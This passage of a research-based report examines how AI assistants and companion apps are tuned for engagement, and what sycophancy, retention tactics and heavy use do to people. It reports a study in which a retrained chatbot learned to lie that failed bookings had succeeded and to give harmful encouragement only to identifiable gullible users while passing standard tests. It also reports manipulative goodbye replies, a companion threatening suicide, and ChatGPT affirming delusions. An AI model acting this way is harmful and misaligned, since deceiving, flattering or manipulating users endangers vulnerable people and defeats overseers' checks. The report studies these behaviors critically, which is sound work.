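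For each step, the team collected recent conversations and had trained annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they were. It trained a model to predict these rankings and used the model's scores as the main reward signal. Real users' behavior was too noisy to be the main signal, but the team used it to help choose training examples, for instance by predicting whether a user would write again within ten minutes. The team then ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on one measure and 19.4% on another.

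Some of what makes a character engaging is also good for the user. Annotators checked for needless refusals and repeated stock phrases, and the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. So a rise in engagement doesn't by itself mean that Meta made the characters more manipulative, but the method doesn't separate engagement gained through manipulation from engagement gained by serving users better.

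Meta's second account concerns an assistant that can use tools and hold long conversations. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, a paper from September, start from a practical problem. An A/B test takes seven days, and Meta's teams produce more candidate versions than they can test. The researchers therefore built a system that predicts how a candidate would affect engagement before any user tries it:

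1. They took records of past conversations and noted whether each user came back for a new session within six hours of the last one ending.
2. They trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to predict this return from the conversation and the assistant's reply.
3. They had each candidate reply at 4,832 fixed points in real conversations. Another model had selected points where a good or bad reply would make the most difference. The classifier scored the replies, and the researchers compared the candidate's average with that of the version it would compete against.
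4. They fed the difference into a formula fitted to the results of earlier A/B tests, along with three other facts known in advance. This step, calibration, turns a score into a predicted change in engagement. One of the extra facts was whether the candidate belonged to a higher or lower tier of model than its competitor.
5. They made no prediction about the direction of the change if the range of likely values included zero.

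Li and colleagues checked the formula's predictions against 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. Some of those experiments had helped them develop the formula, so the fairest test is the last 113 comparisons, from eight experiments that ran after they had finalized it. The formula predicted a clear change in 75 of these. The A/B tests confirmed 58 of those predictions and found no clear change in the other 17. The formula missed 10 of the 68 clear changes the tests found, but it never predicted a rise where there was a clear fall, or the reverse. The classifier alone did much worse, with 31 of 72 predictions in the wrong direction.

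Most of the improvement came from knowing the models' tiers. When a candidate and its competitor were from different tiers, the classifier's prediction was usually wrong, and the formula corrected it. When they were from the same tier, the full system was right in 25 of 42 predictions, compared with 23 of 40 for the classifier alone. Meta mainly needs the system for same-tier comparisons, because it uses the predictions to select checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and to tune system prompts. For those jobs, the system is a moderately useful filter but far from a replacement for A/B tests.

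Li and colleagues write that "the optimization target is not user welfare", and that the six-hour measure cannot distinguish a user who returns because the assistant helped from one who returns because it didn't. For example, a person whose printer still won't work may come back within the hour. The researchers also warn that optimizing for this measure could reward needlessly long interactions. They want the system to decide only which candidates get tested first, and state that randomized experiments and human review remain the basis for launches.

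That is a real safeguard, but the paper's experiments also measure engagement, over seven days. If a candidate increases use in a way that is bad for people, the A/B test will confirm the prediction, and only the human reviewers can object. At OpenAI, the reviewers objected to HH, and the company overruled them.

Choosing among checkpoints can also have much the same effect as a reward signal. A team might train a model only for accuracy and safety, save twenty versions along the way, and release the one with the highest predicted return rate. The released model would have whatever traits bring people back, even though its training used no engagement data.

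System prompts are even easier to optimize because changing one requires no training. A company could add a line asking the model to end its answers with a question, test it for a week and keep it if more people return. Companies can also fix problems quickly this way, as OpenAI did when it reduced HH's flattery overnight. Users normally don't see these changes to the prompt and notice only that the assistant has become more or less chatty.

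These accounts cover only OpenAI and Meta. They don't establish which measures Google, Anthropic or xAI used to choose among versions of their assistants in 2026, and the measures may differ between laboratories.

### Learning whom to flatter

In the business plan example, every user gets the same answer, so a few people who love flattery can't outweigh a majority who prefer candor. A model that can tell its users apart could flatter only those who reward flattery.

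*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce this. Developers had already trained chatbots on real users' engagement. The paper cites work from 2023 and notes that feeds' recommendation systems learn in a similar way. In their own experiments, the researchers had language models play users who asked a chatbot for help and rated it good or bad, then repeatedly retrained the chatbot on those ratings. The chatbot was initially Llama 3, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

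In one situation, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about an error. After a few rounds of training, it often told them the booking had gone through. In another, users talked to it as they might to a therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. They rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

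The researchers then made the therapy situation more realistic by having nearly all users reward sound advice. Only 2% were gullible or overdependent and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from the information it had about them and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. This earns the highest total reward because it pleases both groups.

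This chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, unsurprisingly, since the tests didn't resemble the conversations in which it misbehaved. Adding examples of safe behavior to the training data improved its test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the examples made up to three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some situations. It stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of traveling instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

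These experiments don't show whether this happens in real products, or how often. The simulated users were crude, and the researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice. The models were small compared with commercial assistants, although larger models from a different family, Google's Gemma 2, also learned harmful behavior. The point about information probably does apply to real products. When a company pays annotators to rate answers, the model usually has no information about them and can only learn what pleases people in general. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and an assistant with memory has even more information to use.

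An A/B test could easily miss this kind of targeting, because the susceptible users like what the chatbot tells them and their ratings rise along with everyone else's.

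## Why do people trust assistants that agree with them?

People tend to trust an assistant more when it takes their side than when it tells them they are wrong. This makes trust a poor guide to quality, because people may rate an answer highly just for agreeing with them.

Suppose 100 people show an assistant their job application letters, and 60 of the letters are good (all the numbers are invented). A candid assistant praises the good letters and criticizes the other 40. If 90% of the people it praises and 50% of the people it criticizes trust it, then 54 + 20 = 74 people trust it. A flattering assistant praises every letter, so 90 people trust it, although they can't learn from its praise whether their letters are good. That number would drop to 74 only if 16 of the 36 people who trust it with a poor letter found out and stopped trusting it, but someone who doesn't get an interview rarely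 learns that the letter was the reason.

An assistant can pick up the same bias in training when its rewards come from a model that predicts which answers people will like. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes Anthropic research from 2023 that tested such models on 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that only volcanoes form mountains. The models often scored a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception higher than an accurate one.

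### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models more than 11,000 prompts about personal matters and measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". This probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at 87%, because the paper labels each model with its difference from the 39%. A relative increase of 48% would put them at only 58%. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided they were. The models sided with the poster 51%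 of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it too probably means percentage points.

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

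In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which researchers had instructed either to take the person's side or to disapprove. People whose chatbot took their side were 25% more convinced afterward that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted its ability 8% more and its moral character 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

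The effects on people's judgment were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. In one of these experiments, people who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed it came from AI, but both groups changed their judgment about equally.

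These experiments compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat people's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The agreeable chatbot may have earned more trust only because the other one condemned people. Nobody established who was in the right in the 800 real conflicts, so some people who felt vindicated may have been in the right.

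### Agreement compared with neutrality

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking a side. In their longest experiment, they assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

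Users of the agreeable chatbot felt better understood than the neutral group and found the conversations more helpful. They also intended more strongly to follow its advice, which is close to relying on it. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70).

But they were no more certain of their views than the neutral group. An additional experiment with 1,099 people also did not find that agreement made them blame the other person in a conflict more. Some of the distortion that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from criticism, which makes people reconsider, rather than from agreement.

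When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how much agreement a company would need to add to win more approval. They had 200 people talk with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini about questions such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. People rated the default version 4.26 out of 5 for trust, and a version told to put accuracy before agreement 3.73. Two versions told to flatter did no better than the default, probably because the default was already very agreeable.

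The accuracy-first version also had instructions to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the four versions. The finished emails did not clearly differ in quality, so franker feedback helped little, at least on this easy task.

### Why agreement can make people more certain

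Political conversations have produced stronger effects on belief. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find this effect when comparing against a neutral chatbot.

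*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy. Some chatbots gave people facts that supported or opposed their views, while others only validated them or disagreed. The more extreme attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment came mainly from validation. A company could therefore remove the validation and still leave the one-sided facts that make people's attitudes more extreme.

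Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. Imagine a woman who thinks there is a 50% chance that her boss dislikes her. If he does, 60% of his messages will sound cold, and if he doesn't, 40% will. A cold message picked at random should therefore multiply the odds that he dislikes her by 60/40 = 1.5. She shares her suspicion with an agreeable assistant, which searches his messages for cold ones and shows her five. She calculates odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Her arithmetic would be right if the assistant had picked the messages at random, but it would have found five cold ones whether or not he dislikes her, so they should not have changed her estimate.

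*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in the selection of evidence, which can occur without false statements. In its experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind sets of numbers. Those who used a default GPT model became somewhat more confident over three rounds, while those given randomly chosen examples saw numbers that fitted the true rule but not their guess. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which the assistant confirms a hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the assistant confirms that too. In this model, even an ideally rational user is vulnerable to the spiral.

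An assistant can be agreeable and still shift people's opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in Britain, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Nearly every conversation was sycophantic, but people still moved toward whichever side the researchers had assigned to the model. They also moved in a feminist direction when it had no assigned side. The researchers found no link between sycophancy and opinion change, but one would be hard to detect when almost all the conversations were sycophantic. Sycophancy did affect how people experienced the conversation, so they may have felt supported while the model was changing their minds.

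### How sycophantic are assistants in 2026?

Cheng and colleagues tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced many of them. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini more recently, but it is a small model and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. They gave each version 1,591 conflicts, described once from each side, and counted how often it told both people they were not at fault. They also asked it factual questions and repeatedly challenged its answers.

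| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Told both sides they were not at fault | Right answer after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 19% | 82% |
| Default | 25% | 60% |
| Mildly flattering | 41% | 45% |
| Strongly flattering | 63% | 9% |

All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a test of general knowledge without pushback, so the flattering versions gave in to users despite having about the same general knowledge as the others. The gap between the first two rows shows that a company could make this model give in less often just by changing its instructions, but people trusted the model less with those instructions.

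Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers real conversations from March and April 2026. People asked for personal guidance in about 38,000 of them, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped people see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

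Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% of those where they didn't, and people pushed back most often about relationships. Being able to object is one of the main advantages of a conversation over a page, but it can lead to a worse answer when the first one was right.

Anthropic used these patterns to write practice conversations for training. It then tested its models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between versions, so it can't attribute the whole improvement to the new training. A Claude model graded the responses, and staff checked only a small sample by hand. If the grader tends to accept users' accounts too readily, the true rates could be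 higher.

Anthropic looked for excessive agreement in all kinds of guidance, while Cheng and colleagues counted any endorsement of the user's actions and deliberately included many cases where endorsement was wrong. The gap between Anthropic's 9% and Cheng and colleagues' much higher figures therefore doesn't show that Claude is several times less sycophantic than other assistants.

### When flattery backfires

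Users notice crude flattery, as they did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed users' discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT. About 9.5% expressed serious concern about it and 10% were positive, some because they found the support therapeutic. Only 1.3% reported a problem with trust, including one who wrote, "It's really annoying, and I can't trust its evaluation."

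In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) studied which kinds of agreement put people off. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either moved toward their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Some versions complimented the participants, and others kept a neutral tone. The last column shows how many people who began with a positive or negative opinion kept it or held it more strongly afterward.

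| Tone | Chatbot's position | Authenticity, out of 7 | Kept or strengthened opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Moved toward the user's | 4.09 | 73% |
| Neutral | Stayed balanced | 3.71 | 57% |
| Complimentary | Moved toward the user's | 3.55 | 68% |
| Complimentary | Stayed balanced | 4.03 | 60% |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when it also complimented them. People who found it more authentic trusted it more. The differences are small and the statistical evidence is modest, so the finding needs to be replicated with a larger sample.

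People's comments suggest that they trust a chatbot's agreement more when they believe it could have disagreed, because only then is its agreement evidence that their argument is good. Twenty-six of those whose chatbot both agreed with them and complimented them were skeptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone doubted that it was programmed to agree, although the researchers had instructed it to. He wrote, "I think I was making good points". Constant compliments make it hard to believe that a chatbot could have disagreed, whereas a neutral tone makes it seem to have weighed the argument.

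Trust also depends on whether people can check the answer. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people completed a task with a language model. One group used a model that gave false answers matching what they seemed to believe. They relied on it only 58% of the time, and their stated trust fell, while the other group's rose.

Agreement seems to build trust when it looks independent and the user can't easily check whether it's right, as with a quarrel or a political opinion. It damages trust when the user notices a factual error, or when the praise is so lavish that the assistant would obviously have praised anything. Even then, flattery can work, since it was the only opening tactic linked to successful persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

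This makes user complaints an incomplete safeguard. They can lead a company to remove exclamation marks and extravagant praise, but a calmer assistant that still gives in to its users would attract fewer complaints and might be trusted more.

Assistants can disagree usefully. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and in Rathje and colleagues' experiments disagreeable chatbots made people less extreme. But Rathje's participants saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the agreeable ones as unbiased, so a company that asked users whether its assistant was fair would probably get the wrong answer.

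### Agreement from a feed and from an assistant

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media. In its surveys, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and 4.8% felt less certain. CIP adds that AI is three times less likely than social media to cause doubt. If this compares the shares of people who felt less certain, the share for social media was about 14%. But CIP's summary omits the wording of the questions and the figures for social media. Its conclusion depends on one of those missing figures, the share of people who felt more certain after using social media.

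Self-reports also can't show whether the added certainty was a mistake. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a correct answer should feel more certain. People often go to an assistant with a question and to a feed to pass the time, so they would probably report more certainty after using AI even if it never flattered anyone. People may also be wrong about what changed their minds.

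Still, the two products probably confirm beliefs differently. A feed can support a belief only if somebody has posted something in its favor, while an assistant can write support for a belief that only one person holds, such as a theory about why a sister-in-law missed a birthday dinner.

Ranking a feed by engagement also favors posts that people disagree with, as in the Stanford-led study of X. But training an assistant on approval favors agreement, since people tend to give lower ratings to an assistant that challenges them. In this respect, an assistant could become more of an echo chamber than a feed is.

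Posts in a feed come from people with names and obvious loyalties, while an agreeable assistant tends to look unbiased. Users could ask it for the strongest case against their view, but they have little reason to if they think its answer was already fair.

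## What do retention features and heavy use do to people?

Chatbots can keep people talking after they have tried to leave, and the clearest examples come from companion apps. Heavy users tend to be lonelier and more dependent on their chatbots than light users, though loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more. In trials lasting two to four weeks, chatbots have changed most people's well-being very little. But averages can hide serious harm to a few people, and even a few users in every ten thousand is a lot of people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

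### Features that bring people back

These are the main features that can raise a company's return rate, and where people were likely to meet them in late 2026:

| Feature | How it works | General assistants | Companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing question or offer | Gives the user something easy to reply to | Common | Common |
| Messages the product sends first | Remind the user to open the app | Mostly reminders and briefings | Notifications, on by default in some apps |
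| Streaks and daily rewards | Make the user lose something by missing a day | Rare | In some apps |
| Persona | Gives the user someone to come back to | A choice of tones | The core of the product |
| Memory | Makes answers fit better and switching harder | Common | Common |
| Appeals at goodbye | Make leaving feel rude, or hint at something interesting | Little studied | Common in several apps |

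Most retention features can also be useful. After giving someone a recipe, an assistant may offer to write a shopping list, which saves time for people about to go shopping but also gives others a reason to send another message. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behavior in AI, tries to separate useful features from undesirable ones by counting only tactics that go beyond what the user asked for. Its examples include withholding information the assistant could have given at once, and lines such as "I was waiting for you".

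Companion apps go further. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes an app whose characters write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of companion apps, found that every app it examined had default settings that led users to spend more time or money or give up privacy.

The two kinds of product overlap, however. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so weekly. Most of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT. The researchers also had a language model rate 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they behaved as if they wanted a relationship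 with the user. The ratings rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

### Appeals at goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, especially after a long conversation, which signals that they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o chatted briefly, said goodbye and recorded the reply.

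Two researchers judged 37.4% of the replies on five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and the average across all six was 31%. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies. A character that imitates a clingy lover from fiction might produce them without anyone asking for them, although Flourish shows that an app can avoid them.

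De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. In another, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages people sent afterward | Negative reactions, among those who wrote back | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
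|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 0.23 | – | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 4% | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" (while grabbing the user's arm) | 13% | 1.59 | 33% | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 11% | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 6% | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 21% | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The hint of one more thing produced about 16 times as many messages as an ordinary goodbye (the paper's summary gives "up to 14×"), although people stayed only 98 seconds instead of 16. They stayed for the hint because they were curious. For all five tactics, anger helped explain the extra messages, since some people wrote back to scold the chatbot. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to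 leave, and many were polite about it, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

The hint, the most effective tactic, caused no detectable rise in people's intention to quit. A company that watched engagement and complaints would therefore have reason to drop the grabbed-arm tactic and keep the hint. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a close bond. But each participant said goodbye only once, to an unfamiliar chatbot, and the experiments didn't measure whether anyone came back the next day or actually quit an app.

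Chen and Hiniker studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion while aged 18 to 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed people to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes pushed unwanted sexual conversation. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited largely through online communities, so the study shows that these things happen but not how often.

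### Why heavy users fare worse

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of how ChatGPT affects people emotionally. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,076 people who used its voice mode. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", who had been among the thousand heaviest users of voice on at least one day. They were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may be overrepresented. The researchers also ran automated checks on more than three million conversations and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

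In the other study, a trial titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). At the end, the people who had spent the most time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less, were more emotionally dependent on it and showed more signs of compulsive use. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier scores.

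But the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and be lonelier by the fourth, even if the chatbot has no effect or helps a little. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day can't remove this problem. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month, but the holidays or the season could have caused that.

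Use in the trial was also light. People averaged about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged 28. The trial therefore can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for hours, as many of Character.AI's users did.

People who trusted ChatGPT more also depended on it more. Fang and colleagues measured trust at the end of the month, so they can't tell whether trust led to the dependence or resulted from it.

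Cause is also hard to establish in longer studies. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app maker, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Using chatbots more for companionship predicted more loneliness later, but more loneliness also predicted more use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with people and lower well-being. However, only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

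### Does talking to a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Talking to a chatbot does relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), also led by De Freitas, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. On average they were about a fifth less lonely after a session than before it. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how far models encourage unhealthy attachment, cites two other studies in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as much as human contact did.

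The relief may not build up over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 new students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

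Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either playing word games or using Replika, a popular companion app. After three weeks, the researchers found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review that covers this trial, reports that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a follow-up four weeks later.

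### Liking it less and missing it more

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a friendlier manner makes people more attached. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. The friendliest versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. The researchers controlled the friendliness precisely with a "steering vector", which adjusts the model's internal calculations as it writes. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

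In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and the distant ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A company that chooses between models after a short A/B test could therefore overestimate how much people will like the relationship-seeking one a month later.

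Users of the friendly versions, however, reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. This attachment was strongest with moderately friendly versions, and the typical 2025 model was only somewhat less friendly than those. Whether the AI remembered earlier conversations made little difference to attachment.

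The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signals of dependency because they liked the AI less over time but were sadder to leave it. This is far from a diagnosis, and the figure includes people who used the distant versions. The randomized comparison is more informative. Using a friendly version instead of a distant one raised the share of people showing this pattern by roughly 4 percentage points, and by about 9 points among people who also discussed personal subjects.

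None of this detectably changed people's emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, though, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with a separate group who had used the AI only once suggests that the political conversations helped, not that the personal ones did harm, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to that group at random.

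### What happens when people stop

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blocked AI assistants for 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, randomly assigning them to a break of two weeks or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the trial is better evidence about ordinary assistants than the trials of companions are.

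The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations, and people who took it saw others in person more often. Two weeks after it ended, they were still less lonely than the other participants. Some had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues instead of consulting ChatGPT. An assistant may therefore reduce contact with people just by being a convenient source of help, even if nobody treats it as a friend.

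People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but heavier daily users didn't, which doesn't fit well with the idea that hours of use cause the harm. The break had no clear effect on mood or general well-being.

There are reasons to be somewhat cautious about this result. Participants knew what they had given up, and may have expected to socialize more. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt they couldn't manage without it probably didn't take part.

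Ibrahim and colleagues found that their agreeable chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but they found no change in how much time those people spent with others. Participants in their trial could use other AI as usual, so the two trials tested different things. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who gave up social media socialized more offline and had better well-being. Assistants may displace other people in a similar way, although so far there is evidence only for a small effect on loneliness.

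Reviews of this research have not concluded that chatbots are addictive. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review found that people form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies don't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a broader review, describes dependency as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as a population-wide effect.

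### Severe crises

Trials with a few thousand volunteers are unlikely to detect harm that affects one person in a thousand. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company estimated 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

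These numbers don't measure harm done by ChatGPT, because any product with so many users will have some who are psychotic or manic for unrelated reasons. Estimates of anything this rare are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 5,000 (a hypothetical rate), it would add 160,000 people to the estimate.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and told a corporate recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT, which had periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents have sued OpenAI.

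In any of these cases, ChatGPT might have started the crisis, made an existing one worse or failed to interrupt it. Journalists look for cases involving a chatbot, so their count can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway, or how many others a chatbot helped. Mental health professionals told the reporters that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, were among those most vulnerable to constant validation.

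There are still good reasons to suspect that ChatGPT contributed. Someone with a delusion needs other people to doubt it, but a sycophantic model agrees with it at any hour. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which means they were weakest for the people who used ChatGPT most intensively.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people who had been through delusional spirals. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Chatbots' false claims to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send and receive them.

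OpenAI had some warning in 2020, when its staff saw people become dependent on Replika, which then used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy there, told the reporters that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". GPT-5 challenged delusions more, and Stanford psychiatrists who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems. That is evidence that the replies improved, but nobody has yet shown that fewer people had crises as a result.

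### When a warmer model is withdrawn

Many users were upset when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. They called GPT-5 cold and robotic and campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, but in early 2026 it announced that it would retire the model in February, which led to more protests.

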